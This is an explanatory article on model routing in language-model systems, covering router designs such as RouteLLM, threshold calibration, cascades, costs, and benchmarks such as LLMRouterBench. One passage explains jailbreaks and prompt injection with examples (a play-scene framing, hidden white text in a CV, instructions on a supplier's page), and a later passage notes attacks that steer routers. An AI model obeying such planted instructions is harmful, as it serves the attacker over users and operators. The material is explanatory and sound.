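# Model routing in language-model systems: security and evaluation

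## What a model router is and where routing happens

A model router is software that decides which of several AI models handles a request. Many products that look like a single assistant contain one. The user types into one box, and the router sends the text to a small, cheap model, a large, expensive one, or one that is good at a particular kind of work. The router and the models it can choose from make up the routed system, which is what the user interacts with.

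In the notation of *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026), a router is a function *r* that assigns each query *x* one model, *r*(*x*), from a pool of *k* models, *M* = {*m*₁, …, *m*ₖ}. A second function measures the quality of the response (accuracy on multiple-choice questions, for example), and a third measures the cost of producing it, which depends on the model, the query and the length of the output. A function that returns the same model for every query also fits the definition, and it is a useful baseline because any router that does more work ought to perform better.

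The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) treats the router as a layer separate from the models it selects among, making one decision per query. The survey contrasts this with a cascade, which tries a cheap model first and escalates to a more capable one if the answer looks inadequate. Working systems often combine the two. Engineers also use "routing" to describe selection inside a single model or among add-ons to it.

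### Why operators use routers

For most operators, the companies that run the products, cost is the main concern. Providers charge by the token, the word fragment in which language models read and write. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source router, reports that prices per token vary by a factor of ten. Summarising an email rarely requires the most expensive models. *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠* (潘), a survey of the routing business, reports that the data-analytics company Palantir cut computing costs by 97% by moving a task from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, though this is a single case chosen by the vendor.

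Speed and quality matter too. The payments company Stripe notes that coding agents, customer-service bots and fraud checks need different abilities and response times, and justify different levels of spending, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026). Models also have different strengths. In tests, a system built by the Japanese laboratory Sakana AI sent mathematics problems mainly to GPT-5.5 and science problems to Google's Gemini, as 潘 also reports. A router can in principle outperform every model in its pool if the models' strengths complement one another.

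Operators also route requests to reduce several kinds of risk. A hospital may want to keep sensitive questions on its own machines, and Liu and colleagues describe a configuration that sends them only to models on the premises. Some operators answer risky requests with a different, usually less capable model, an arrangement called fallback. Others want a second provider for when the usual one is overloaded. The software-monitoring company Datadog found in 2026 that around 5% of AI requests in production fail, and that capacity limits cause nearly 60% of those failures.

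These aims conflict. Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company, released a router in public beta in autumn 2026. In Cloudflare's own tests, the router cost a third as much as sending everything to Claude Opus 5.5, but its success rate was ten points lower, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). Whether the savings justify the extra failures depends on the task and on who bears the consequences.

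### The spread of routing in 2026

Routing reached a wide audience in 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT began switching between models according to the complexity of the prompt. It became ordinary infrastructure during 2026. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that traffic through one intermediary between developers and model providers grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. These figures include requests in which the developer named the model, so they are better evidence of growth in a layer where routing can happen than of how often software chooses the model.

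GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, is better evidence on that point. By late June 2026, GitHub had removed manual model choice from its Free and Student plans, as Dutch IT Channel's *GitHub schrapt handmatige modelkeuze voor gratis Copilot-varianten* reported. An automatic router now picks the model for these users, based on the task, service availability and plan limits. In October, GitHub (2026) made another option generally available, Copilot Fusion, which chooses and coordinates several models for the user.

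### One request, five choices

A customer of a hypothetical online kitchen-appliance shop tells its support assistant that the glass in an oven door cracked after two weeks, asks for a refund and attaches a photograph. Software makes as many as five separate choices between that message and the reply. A real product may involve only one or two of these choices, and may make them in a different order.

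The shop's software first sends the message to a routing service, a third-party intermediary that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to many model providers. OpenRouter, one such service, offers more than 400 models. Several providers often compete to run the same model, so even when a request names a model, any of them might run it. The shop chooses which service to use and can usually set priorities. *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026) lists cost, speed, performance and which providers to trust with data. The service decides where to send the request within those limits. Providers can influence the decision through their prices and reliability, and the service's owner can influence it through the rules it sets. Stripe announced on 10 November 2026 that it had completed its purchase of OpenRouter. When the deal became public in August, OpenRouter (2026)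 promised that routing would remain driven by "what's best for you, the user", but a customer would find that hard to check from outside.

A safety classifier then reads the message. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and a safety classifier is a smaller model that checks for risky content. It can make the same two kinds of mistake as an email spam filter. A spam filter can put a job offer in the junk folder, which is a false positive, or false alarm. It can also let a fake letter from the bank into the inbox, which is a false negative, or miss. A stricter setting produces fewer misses but more false alarms, so somebody has to decide which mistake is worse. If the customer writes that the oven door "exploded", a classifier that looks for talk of weapons might raise a false alarm.

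The people who build such classifiers are concerned with two kinds of misuse, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model do something its rules forbid. If a chatbot refuses to teach someone lock-picking, for example, they might ask for a scene in a play where a locksmith explains the craft to an apprentice, step by step. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model will process. A job applicant might add a line of white text to a white page of their CV, telling the screening software to rank them first. In the shop's case, the instruction could be on a supplier's product page that the assistant looks up, without the customer being involved.

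Several parties share control of this layer. The operator decides which checks run, how strict they are and what happens after an alarm. The classifier's developer has determined through training what it can recognise. The customer and anyone else whose text ends up in the request influence the result through their wording. In the router that Liu and colleagues describe, the checks for jailbreaks and personal data run in the same stage that gathers information for choosing a model. Checks that need a neural network take 10 to 120 milliseconds, while simple ones such as keyword matching take less than one.

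The router then picks a model. In Liu and colleagues' design, the operator writes rules that join conditions with "and", "or" and "not". The shop could write a rule for messages that are about refunds and come from logged-in customers. Each rule has its own list of permitted models, and an algorithm selects one from the list for the best-matching rule. Each rule also has its own safety settings, so a rule for customer support can filter personal data strictly while a rule for programming questions omits that check. Other routers use a trained model to score the request.

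A router can base its choice only on the input it reads. Microsoft (2026) tells developers that its router, which chooses among 28 models, accepts images but decides on the text alone, so the photograph of the cracked glass would not affect the choice. Microsoft also warns that a very long request succeeds only if the router picks a model with a context window large enough to hold it, so to a customer the assistant would seem to fail at random.

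Several parties can control or influence routing. OpenRouter's automatic router lets users set their preference between cost and quality on a scale from 0 to 10, but 潘 reports that Not Diamond supplies the underlying technology. A shop using the router would therefore choose the setting, while a supplier it may never have dealt with would determine how that setting affects routing. Employers can also take the choice of model away from their staff or give it back. The tyre maker Michelin turned off Copilot's automatic model selection by default in September 2026 (Masseboeuf, 2026, *Why we turned Copilot's Auto mode off by default*). The shop's customers have no setting to adjust, but their requests can still influence the choice. Cloudflare's router scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, so a customer who adds a sentence about a cut hand or a lawyer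 probably raises the stakes score without knowing it exists.

Suppose the router has picked an open model that a hosting company runs for the shop. Before the model answers, the host's software loads an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour for one task, here handling refunds. A host may keep many adapters but have fast memory for only a few, so its software must choose which to keep ready and which to apply. The shop and the host control which adapters are available, and whoever trained an adapter determined what it does. If the software matches adapters to requests by similarity, the customer's wording also affects which one it applies.

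The last choice happens inside the model. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small internal router, the gate, sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, the experts. The gate's behaviour comes from training, so the model's developer controls it only indirectly, and nobody at the shop can set it. The customer's text influences its choices token by token. Liu and colleagues compare their own rules with such a gate and point out that people can edit and formally verify the rules because they are written as logic. A gate consists of learned numbers, so it has no equivalent text to inspect.

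### Three separate questions about a router

The customer gets a reply under the name of the shop's assistant. Judging the routing behind that reply involves three separate questions, and a favourable answer to one does not settle the other two.

When a router chooses between a strong model, which is more capable and more expensive, and a weak model, it can make two kinds of mistake. If its job is to spot the requests that need the strong model, a false positive wastes money by sending an easy question to the strong model, and a false negative sends a hard question to the weak model, which answers it poorly. Researchers usually count these mistakes on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with agreed marking. *RouteJudge* (2026) argues that such tests measure whether a router picks the model that scores best on the benchmark, which may not be the model users would prefer once they weigh quality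 against price and waiting time.

Requests also change after the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the requests a component was tuned on and those it later receives. For example, the shop might tune its router in spring, when most messages concern deliveries, and then receive messages about a product recall in August. A long conversation can create a similar problem. InfoQ reports that practitioners have asked how Cloudflare's estimate of the stakes can stay accurate over a long session with an agent. Their doubt is understandable, because a message as simple as "yes, go ahead" may authorise a payment.

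Accuracy on ordinary requests does not measure whether someone can deliberately make a router choose badly. A router may be right on 95 of 100 honest messages and still be wrong every time for a person who has learned which messages it gets wrong. The people with a motive include a customer who wants the shop to pay for the most expensive model, someone looking for the model with the weakest safeguards, and a provider who earns money on each request it receives. No wording can steer a router that always returns the same model, so it is perfectly secure in this respect, but that model may be a terrible choice for half the requests.

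The shop's customer almost certainly cannot tell which model the router chose. The shop may have a log or an itemised bill, but both come from the companies whose choice it wants to check. Even users with good records can misunderstand how their requests are routed. Masseboeuf checked six beliefs about Copilot's automatic selection against three days of measurements, and Michelin changed its default as a result. Most users have no such records. Not knowing which model answered matters for safety as well as for billing, because developers test and report on named models, and the user cannot tell which test results apply to the answer.

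## How a router scores a request and picks a model

Many routers choose between just two models, a strong one and a weak one. Before either model answers, the router estimates the chance that the strong model would give the better answer, and compares that estimate with a threshold. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, write the rule for a request *q* and a threshold α between 0 and 1 as:

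- strong model if P(strong wins | *q*) ≥ α
- weak model if P(strong wins | *q*) < α

The estimate is based on data about how models performed on earlier requests. The operator sets the threshold according to how much they are willing to spend. A higher threshold sends more requests to the weak model, which lowers the cost, while a threshold of 0 sends every request to the strong model. Changing the threshold requires no retraining, so an operator can adjust to a smaller budget the same day.

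The rule depends on how much better the stronger model would handle the request, not on how difficult the request is. If both models will fail on a hard question, paying for the stronger one gains nothing. Some commercial routers still score how complex a request looks, because that is easier to judge from the text alone.

### Four open designs

RouteLLM is an open-source framework from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the companies Anyscale and Canva. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) calls it the most prominent routing method based on preference data, meaning records of which of two answers somebody preferred. RouteLLM includes four routers, each of which estimates the strong model's chance of winning from the text of a request.

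Most of the training data comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Ong and colleagues began with 80,000 of these comparisons. After they removed very short prompts and set some data aside, they had 65,000 comparisons among 64 models. On average, each pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of the votes, which is too little to learn from. They therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by Arena score, treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak, and pooled the votes. They kept each question and the winner but discarded the answers, since a router has to choose a model before any answer exists.

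They also tried adding two other datasets. The first was about 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where the answer key replaces the vote. The second was about 120,000 comparisons between answers from GPT-4 and from Mixtral 8x7B, a cheaper open model. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, for around $700 in total. Having GPT-4 judge its own answers can introduce bias, and the researchers say they followed recommended practice to reduce it.

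Similarity-weighted ranking, the first design, looks up how models did on similar questions. An embedding model converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The router calculates the similarity *S* between this embedding and that of each question in the training data. It gives each past vote a weight of 10^(1+*S*), so a vote on a question with a similarity of 1 has a weight of 100, and one with a similarity of 0 has a weight of 10. The router then fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for rating contestants from the results of their contests, to the weighted votes. This gives a strength ξₛ for the strong side and ξ_w for the weak side, and the estimate is 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_w − ξₛ)).

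This router needs no advance training, but it has to repeat the fitting for every request. The weights also give unrelated votes considerable influence, because a closely matching question counts only ten times as much as an irrelevant one and the data contain tens of thousands of votes. The estimate therefore probably stays near the overall average for most requests.

The second design, matrix factorization, comes from recommendation systems, which predict how a viewer would rate a film they have not seen. Here the router predicts how well a model would answer a question it has not been asked. Each model *M* has a learned list of numbers, *v_M*. The router converts the request's embedding, *v_q*, into a list of the same length, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and takes a weighted sum of the results. In symbols, the quality estimate is

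δ(*M*, *q*) = *w*₂ᵀ(*v_M* ⊙ (*W*₁ᵀ*v_q* + *b*)),

where ⊙ is the entry-by-entry multiplication, and training on the votes sets *w*₂, *W*₁, *b* and the models' lists. The router subtracts the weak model's estimate from the strong model's and passes the difference through the sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the router's quality estimates are 1.2 for the strong model and 0.8 for the weak one. The difference is 0.4. Since e^(−0.4) is about 0.67, the sigmoid gives 1 / 1.67, or about 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5 the request goes to the strong model, and with a threshold of 0.7 it goes to the weak one. Estimates of 5.2 and 4.8 would also give 0.60, because the calculation uses only the difference.

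The third design uses BERT, a small language model that Google introduced in 2018. BERT converts the request into a list of numbers, and a final layer uses them to calculate the probabilities. The researchers adjusted all of BERT's weights on the preference data. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with three outputs, for a win by the strong model, a tie and a win by the weak model. If the outputs are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the strong model's score is 0.4. Counting ties in the strong model's favour would raise its score to 0.8, which could change where the request goes.

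The fourth design fine-tunes a larger language model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Ong and colleagues describe adding the possible outcomes of a vote to the model's vocabulary as extra tokens. The model reads the request inside an instruction, and the estimate comes from the probabilities it assigns to those tokens as the next word. Zhang and colleagues instead describe the router as predicting how good the weak model's answer would be on a scale from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counting as good enough. If it gives 4 a probability of 0.30 and 5 a probability of 0.25, the strong model's score is 1 − (0.30 + 0.25) = 0.45. Under this description, the router judges whether the weak model is adequate without directly comparing it with the strong one.

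Ong and colleagues measured what each router costs to run on rented cloud machines.

| Design | Basis of the score | Training | Cost per million requests | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | Past votes, weighted by similarity | None in advance | $39.26 | 2.9 |
| Matrix factorization | Difference between two quality estimates | About 10 passes over the data on one small GPU | $3.32 | 155 |
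| BERT classifier | Small language model reading the request | About 2,000 steps on two GPUs | $3.19 | 70 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | Larger language model reading the request | About 2,000 steps on eight large GPUs | $5.23 | 42 |

The most expensive router added at most 0.4% to the cost of generating answers with GPT-4. The designs differ more clearly in speed. Similarity-weighted ranking is slow enough that a busy service would need many machines to run it.

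The training data mattered at least as much as the design. After training on Chatbot Arena votes alone, all four routers did about as well as random choice on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On open-ended questions, the BERT router had to send 78% of requests to GPT-4 to close half of the quality gap between the two models, whereas random choice needed 49%. When the comparisons judged by GPT-4 were added to its training data, the same design needed only 20%. Adding the 1,500 MMLU questions, which made up less than 2% of the training data, lifted all four routers above random choice on MMLU. Because those questions came from the benchmark used for the test, the result supports collecting examples of one's own traffic but does not show that a router will cope with unfamiliar requests.

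The routers handled unfamiliar models better. On the open-ended questions, the researchers replaced GPT-4 and Mixtral with two Claude 3 models and then with two Llama 3.1 models, without retraining the routers. The routers still did much better than random choice. They had apparently learned something general about which questions separate strong models from weak ones.

### Setting the threshold

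Operators usually choose the threshold to fit a budget rather than setting it at 0.5, which would send a request to the strong model whenever that model is more likely than not to win. To calibrate the threshold, they run the router on a sample of requests, list the scores, and choose the value that sends the desired share to the strong model. For an even split, this is the median score.

The median scores that Zhang and colleagues report show why a threshold chosen for one setting can't be reused in another. For the matrix factorization router, the median was 0.16 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, 0.24 on MMLU and 0.26 on GSM8K. For the BERT router, the medians on the same three sets were between 0.51 and 0.59. A score of 0.3 is therefore high for the matrix factorization router but low for the BERT router. For similarity-weighted ranking, the three medians were less than 0.01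 apart, which fits the suspicion that its scores stay close to an average.

Some arithmetic with invented prices shows what is at stake. Suppose a request costs $0.02 on the strong model and $0.002 on the weak one. If a share *s* of requests goes to the strong model, the average cost is

0.02*s* + 0.002(1 − *s*).

Splitting requests evenly between the strong and weak models costs $0.011 a request on average, 45% less than using the strong model for everything. The saving is below 50% because the weak model also costs money. For a million requests, the bill drops from $20,000 to $11,000.

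Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, found a calibration failure while preparing a study of attacks on the RouteLLM designs. They wanted each router to send half of the requests to the strong model. When they set the thresholds on Chatbot Arena questions and then used them on MMLU and GSM8K, about 98% of the questions went to the strong model. At the invented prices, an operator who had budgeted $11,000 for a million requests would pay $19,640, which is $360 (1.8%) less than sending every request to the strong model.

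This result came from the new questions receiving higher scores than the chat questions, as the medians above would suggest, and not from an attack on the routers or a change to the models. Some of those high scores may have been justified, since a strong model may well have a larger advantage on exam questions than in casual chat. Even so, an operator whose prices assume an even split would face higher costs than planned.

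Smaller mismatches between the calibration data and the requests also mattered. Shafran and colleagues used the chat-based thresholds for MT-Bench because its open-ended questions are closer to chat, but the routers still sent between 57% and 81% of requests to the strong model. With only 72 questions, chance could explain the 57% but hardly the 81%. For MMLU and GSM8K, they recalibrated on 1,000 questions from each benchmark, and the strong model then received between 43% and 56% of requests. In all, they needed twelve thresholds, one for each of the four routers on each of the three benchmarks.

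The opposite error would be harder to notice. If an operator calibrated the matrix factorization router on exam questions and then used it for chat, most requests would score below the threshold and go to the weak model. The answers would get worse, but the bill would be under budget, so an operator who checked only the bill would not notice.

Operators can easily repeat the calibration because it requires only a sample of recent requests and no correct answers. Checking whether the weak model's answers were good enough takes more work because somebody has to grade them. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* encourages customers to evaluate both cost and quality on their own workload, which is sensible because thresholds transfer poorly between workloads.

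### Cascades

A cascade gets an answer from the cheap model first and then evaluates it, so it doesn't need to predict which model will do better. FrugalGPT, an early example that Shafran and colleagues describe, tries several models in order of price and stops at the first answer that a classifier accepts. In AutoMix, according to Ong and colleagues, the small model checks its own answer before the request goes any further.

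With two models, the expected cost of a request is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ is the first model's price, *c*₂ is the second model's price and *e* is the escalation rate, the share of requests that go on to the second model. Every request pays for the first model, whether or not anyone uses its answer. With the invented prices and an escalation rate of 50%, the cost is $0.002 + 0.5 × $0.02 = $0.012, compared with $0.011 for a router that sends half of the requests straight to the strong model. A third model would add its own price multiplied by the share of requests that reach it.

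By the same formula, a cascade at these prices stops saving money when 90% of requests escalate. At 98%, a request would cost $0.0216 on average, 8% more than using the strong model alone. Bad calibration can therefore increase the bill with a cascade, whereas with a router it eliminates nearly all of the savings. These figures leave out the cost of checking the answers, which is small for a simple classifier but can be substantial if a language model does the checking.

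A router uses only the question to make its decision, while a cascade can also use the first model's answer and may catch a calculation that does not add up or a program that fails to run. A cascade works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A fluent, confident mistake can still pass the check, and the request then never reaches the strong model. Users whose requests escalate also have to wait for two models in succession, which Ong and colleagues give as a reason for choosing one model in advance.

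### Reasoning effort and decisions over several turns

Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouter*, put routers and cascades into a single framework. At each step, the system looks at the request, whatever it knows about the user and any answers collected so far. It then either sends the request to a model or stops and returns an answer. A one-shot router stops after the first model, while a cascade may continue. In each case the aim is to maximise the expected value of

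quality − λ × cost,

where λ sets how much quality the operator would give up to save a dollar.

With the same two prices, suppose the strong model's expected quality is 0.90 and the weak model's is 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ = 10, the strong model scores 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and the weak model scores 0.75 − 0.02 = 0.73, so the request goes to the weak model. With λ = 5, the scores are 0.80 and 0.74, so it goes to the strong model. The operator has changed only how much weight money gets, which is also what changing the threshold does in the two-model rule. Unlike that rule, this one extends easily to more than two options and accounts for how much better an answer is, as well as how likely it is to be better.

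The additional options can be different settings of the same model. Many current models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text they produce while working on a problem before they answer. Providers generally charge for that text as output. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, gives the price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $20 per million output tokens. At that price, an output of 1,000 tokens costs two cents, and one of 5,000 tokens, most of them reasoning, costs ten cents. A router that chooses both a model and an effort setting can treat "Opus, low effort" and "Opus, high effort" as separate options with separate prices. This makes its prediction harder, because it has to estimate how much extra reasoning will help as well as which model is better.

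LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting applications to model providers, sells routers of this kind. One sorts requests into four tiers, and the top two use the same Opus model at different effort settings. LiteLLM compared two versions of the classifier on 21 tasks. The older version solved 11 tasks for $14.06. It sent only 16% of the agent's turns to Opus, but those turns accounted for about 55% of the total cost. The newer version never used Opus and solved 14 tasks for $9.78. With so few tasks, the difference of three could easily be due to chance.

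Agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools, give a router more information than a single question does. Another LiteLLM router tries to identify which phase of the work an agent has reached. In the company's example configuration, exploring code goes to the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash, checking goes to Claude Haiku 4.5, and writing the changes goes to Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort. The router identifies the phase in less than a millisecond, without calling another model.

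More elaborate routers break a request into parts, send the parts to several models and combine the results. Feng and colleagues found that this did not consistently beat picking a single model. They compared routers on the same questions with the same set of models, and counted the cost of every call used to divide the work or merge the answers. The extra rounds often added expense and redundant information. Whether they helped depended on how capable the model dividing and merging the work was, so an operator may need a fairly strong model just to run the router.

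### Cloudflare's Auto Router and long sessions

Cloudflare announced its Auto Router on 30 September 2026 as part of AI Gateway, its service for managing an application's traffic to AI models. According to Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026), a classifier at the edge of the company's network, on servers close to users, scores each request's complexity, ambiguity, stakes and context dependence (how far the message relies on what came before it). The router weighs the expected quality of an answer against the cost of its tokens.

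The complexity and ambiguity scores are indirect signs of the strong model's chance of winning, while the stakes score measures how much harm a bad answer would do. Including stakes makes sense because an operator should be willing to pay the same amount for a smaller improvement in quality when a mistake would do more harm.

In Cloudflare's own test, the router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and had a success rate ten percentage points lower. These figures give a rough estimate of when the router is worth using. If a request costs *C* on Opus, the router saves two thirds of *C* per request and causes one extra failure in every ten requests. It therefore saves money overall only if a failure costs less than about 6.7 times *C*, or 13 cents for a two-cent request. A poor newsletter summary probably costs less than that, while a support reply that an employee has to rewrite costs far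 more. The calculation assumes that the operator's requests resemble those in the test and that every failure costs the same. The stakes score is meant to account for differences between failures, so the router could do better than this average if the score is accurate.

Evidence on other complexity scores is mixed. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* compared two of the company's routers with a shuffled control, which cost the same but assigned requests to models at random. The router that compared the meaning of requests did significantly better than the control, but the one that scored complexity with fixed rules did not. Cloudflare's classifier may well be better than fixed rules, but this result is a reason to test it against a shuffled control too.

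InfoQ reports that practitioners have doubts about routing in long agent sessions, where part of the difficulty is deciding what the classifier should read. TrueFoundry, which sells a competing gateway, has its classifier ignore earlier turns, the assistant's replies and messages from tools. This keeps classification fast, but a short instruction looks simple even when it refers to something complicated. In LiteLLM's test on 21 programming tasks, having the classifier read the last three user messages instead of one raised the number of tasks solved from 14 to 16 and the cost by 44%, from $12.86 to $18.58. Using a better classifier that read only one message also raised the number solved to 16, at a cost of $14.34.

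Another approach is to keep a session on the model it started with. LiteLLM turned this option off by default after finding that it lowered quality without reducing costs. TrueFoundry compromises by letting a conversation move up to a more expensive tier but never back down. This protects users from a sudden drop in quality, but one difficult question early in a session makes every later message expensive, even simple ones.

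Switching models also costs money. Diogo (2026) explains in *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me* that an agent sends its whole context back to the model at every turn, so the number of tokens processed grows roughly with the square of the session's length. Providers give a large discount on text that a model has recently processed and stored in a cache. According to Franzen, input to Opus 5.5 normally costs $4 per million tokens, but $0.20 when cached. Another model cannot use that cache, so it has to process the whole context afresh.

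Suppose a session has reached 100,000 tokens, and the router can send the next message to Opus or to a model with a tenth of Opus's normal prices. Opus would cost 2 cents to read the cached context and 1 cent to write a 500-token reply, for a total of 3 cents. The cheaper model has no cached copy of the context, so it would cost 4 cents to read it and, at $2 per million output tokens, 0.1 cents to write the reply, for a total of 4.1 cents.

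The switch could still save money if the session stayed on the cheaper model long enough, since that model would then have its own cache. A router that prices each message separately would not account for either effect.

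## Measuring whether a router chooses well

A router's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it chooses well, because a router that sent every query to one excellent model would also score highly. Researchers therefore compare a router with two reference points. The lower one is the best single model, which is the model in the pool with the highest average performance. The upper one is the oracle, a hypothetical router that has every model's result in advance and always picks a model that succeeds, if there is one. The difference between their scores is the oracle gap.

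Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Model A gets 80 right. Model B gets 70 right, including 12 of the 20 that A gets wrong. The best single model scores 80, the oracle scores 92 and the gap is 12. A router sends ten questions to B and the rest to A. Only B can answer six of those ten, and only A can answer the other four. Compared with using A alone, the router gains six correct answers and loses four, so it scores 82 and closes a sixth of the gap.

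In symbols, let *Y*ᵢₘ be 1 if model *m* answers question *i* correctly and 0 if it does not. For *N* questions, the gap is

(1/*N*) Σᵢ maxₘ *Y*ᵢₘ − maxₘ (1/*N*) Σᵢ *Y*ᵢₘ.

The oracle picks the best model for each question and then averages, while the baseline averages first and then picks one model for everything.

### Quality at a given cost

Operators need a curve rather than a single score to evaluate a router, because accuracy alone leaves out cost. At each threshold, the router has an average cost per request and an average quality. Plotting these two values across the full range of thresholds gives the cost-quality curve.

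The previous section used invented prices of $0.02 per request for the strong model and $0.002 for the weak one, with expected quality of 0.90 and 0.75. Sending a random half of the requests to the strong model costs $0.011 per request and gives a quality of 0.825. On a plot of quality against cost, random splits of every size lie on the straight line between the two models, so a router chooses better than random only where its results are above that line. Even then, a third model may be a better option than the router. For example, a model that costs $0.008 per request and has a quality of 0.87 is both cheaper and better than a router that reaches 0.86 for $0.011.

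*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots routers and single models on the same chart to find the Pareto frontier, the set of options whose cost cannot be lowered without losing quality and whose quality cannot be raised without paying more. For each router, it also reports the highest accuracy at any setting, relative to the best single model, and the largest saving at any setting that is at least as accurate as that model.

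Routers may rank differently depending on how much weight an evaluation gives to cost. Feng and colleagues found that a router called RouterDC ranked first on general language tasks when cost was ignored, but tenth of eleven when cost had the most weight. Another router ranked near the bottom on visual tasks when only quality counted, but first once cost had substantial weight.

### Hindsight, advance baselines and luck

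The best single model can mean the one that scored best on the test itself (a hindsight baseline) or the one that scored best on earlier data (an advance baseline). A real operator has to choose from earlier data. The two baselines can differ because the best score in a group is usually partly due to luck.

Take two models that each have a true error rate of 10%, and test both on 100 requests. Each makes ten errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. If their errors are independent, the better-looking model makes about

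10 − 3/√π ≈ 8.3

errors on average. Its apparent error rate is therefore about 8.3%, although it is no better than the other model. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) describes the same bias in the scores of language models that developers select by their test results.

The effect grows with the number of candidates. The apparent winner among ten such models would have a measured error rate of between 5% and 6%. More data reduces the effect. With two models and 1,000 requests, the winner's measured error rate is about 9.5%. The effect is also smaller if the models tend to fail on the same requests, because their measured error rates then tend to rise and fall together.

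A router with a true error rate of 9% is better than either model, but it appears worse than the hindsight baseline of 8.3%. If the researcher instead picks a model using 100 earlier requests and scores it on new ones, that model's expected error rate is 10%. The router's is one point lower, which is the true difference. A developer who tries ten versions of a router and reports the best test score gives the router the same advantage that hindsight gives the baseline.

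The effect of hindsight selection depends on the test. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) found that it made no difference with LLMRouterBench's full set of models but did under distribution shift, including in tests that measured harm instead of accuracy.

A claim that a router beats the best single model depends on which single models were tested. Feng and colleagues report that learned routers beat the strongest fixed model by 14.6% in relative terms, but their main results include only two fixed models, the smallest and the largest of the 18 in the pool. The 14.6% matches the gap on general language tasks, where RouterDC scored 80.56 and the largest model scored 70.29. The smallest model beat the largest in four of the seven columns of results, so size was a poor guide to strength, and one of the other 16 models may have been better than both. Averaged over all the tasks, RouterDC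 scored 36.32, below even the smallest model's 37.94.

### LLMRouterBench and the routing plateau

Developers have usually tested each new router on their own choice of models and questions, which makes the results hard to compare. LLMRouterBench, released in January 2026, compares ten routing methods on a common test. Li and colleagues collected answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. They report over 400,000 instances, each being one model's answer to one question, although their detailed count is 391,645.

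One pool contains 20 small models of around 7 billion parameters and is used to test accuracy alone. The other contains 13 flagship models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and is used to test accuracy against cost. Nine of the ten routing methods have published code, and the tenth is OpenRouter's commercial router. The simple baseline is the model with the highest average accuracy across the datasets, picked in hindsight. In the flagship pool, that model is GPT-5.

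*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) lists the average scores for the small models. The last column below follows from those scores.

| Method | Average accuracy | Share of oracle gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.79% | None |
| RouterDC | 61.33% | None |
| Best single model | 68.01% | Baseline |
| GraphRouter | 70.29% | 10% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.24% | 14% |
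| MODEL-SAT | 71.88% | 16% |
| Avengers | 71.94% | 17% |
| Best model for each dataset, in hindsight | 73.10% | 22% |
| Oracle | 91.64% | 100% |

Four of the five routers scored within 1.7 points of one another, and RouterDC did worse than the baseline. The highest-scoring router, Avengers, groups similar questions together and needs no neural-network training. It scored within 1.2 points of a hypothetical router that uses the best model for each dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that much of what routers gain may come from telling apart broad subjects such as mathematics and code.

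The routers did badly on questions that few models could answer, which is where choosing well matters most. On 410 test questions, at most three of the 20 models were right. Avengers picked a correct model for 24.6% of these questions. Random choice would have done so for at most 15%, so the router had learned something.

Results in the flagship pool varied more. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or up to 31.7% cheaper at the same accuracy. Several others could not match GPT-5's accuracy at any setting. OpenRouter's router scored 24.7% below GPT-5. It chose from OpenRouter's own, larger set of models, which the researchers could not change, so the result applies to the product at the time and does not isolate its routing method.

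*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison of 21 methods on five benchmarks, also found that the best methods scored almost the same. The top five differed by only 0.22 points on average, and the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. A simple method that looks up the most similar past questions was at or near the top on every benchmark.

The leading routers often chose different models, disagreeing on up to 70% of questions in some comparisons. Each router succeeded on roughly as many questions that another failed as the reverse, so their total scores were almost equal. Lu and colleagues think routers mostly learn which models are good in general and struggle to predict which will succeed on a particular question. Questions that few models could answer were a minority on every benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between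 the routers and the oracle.

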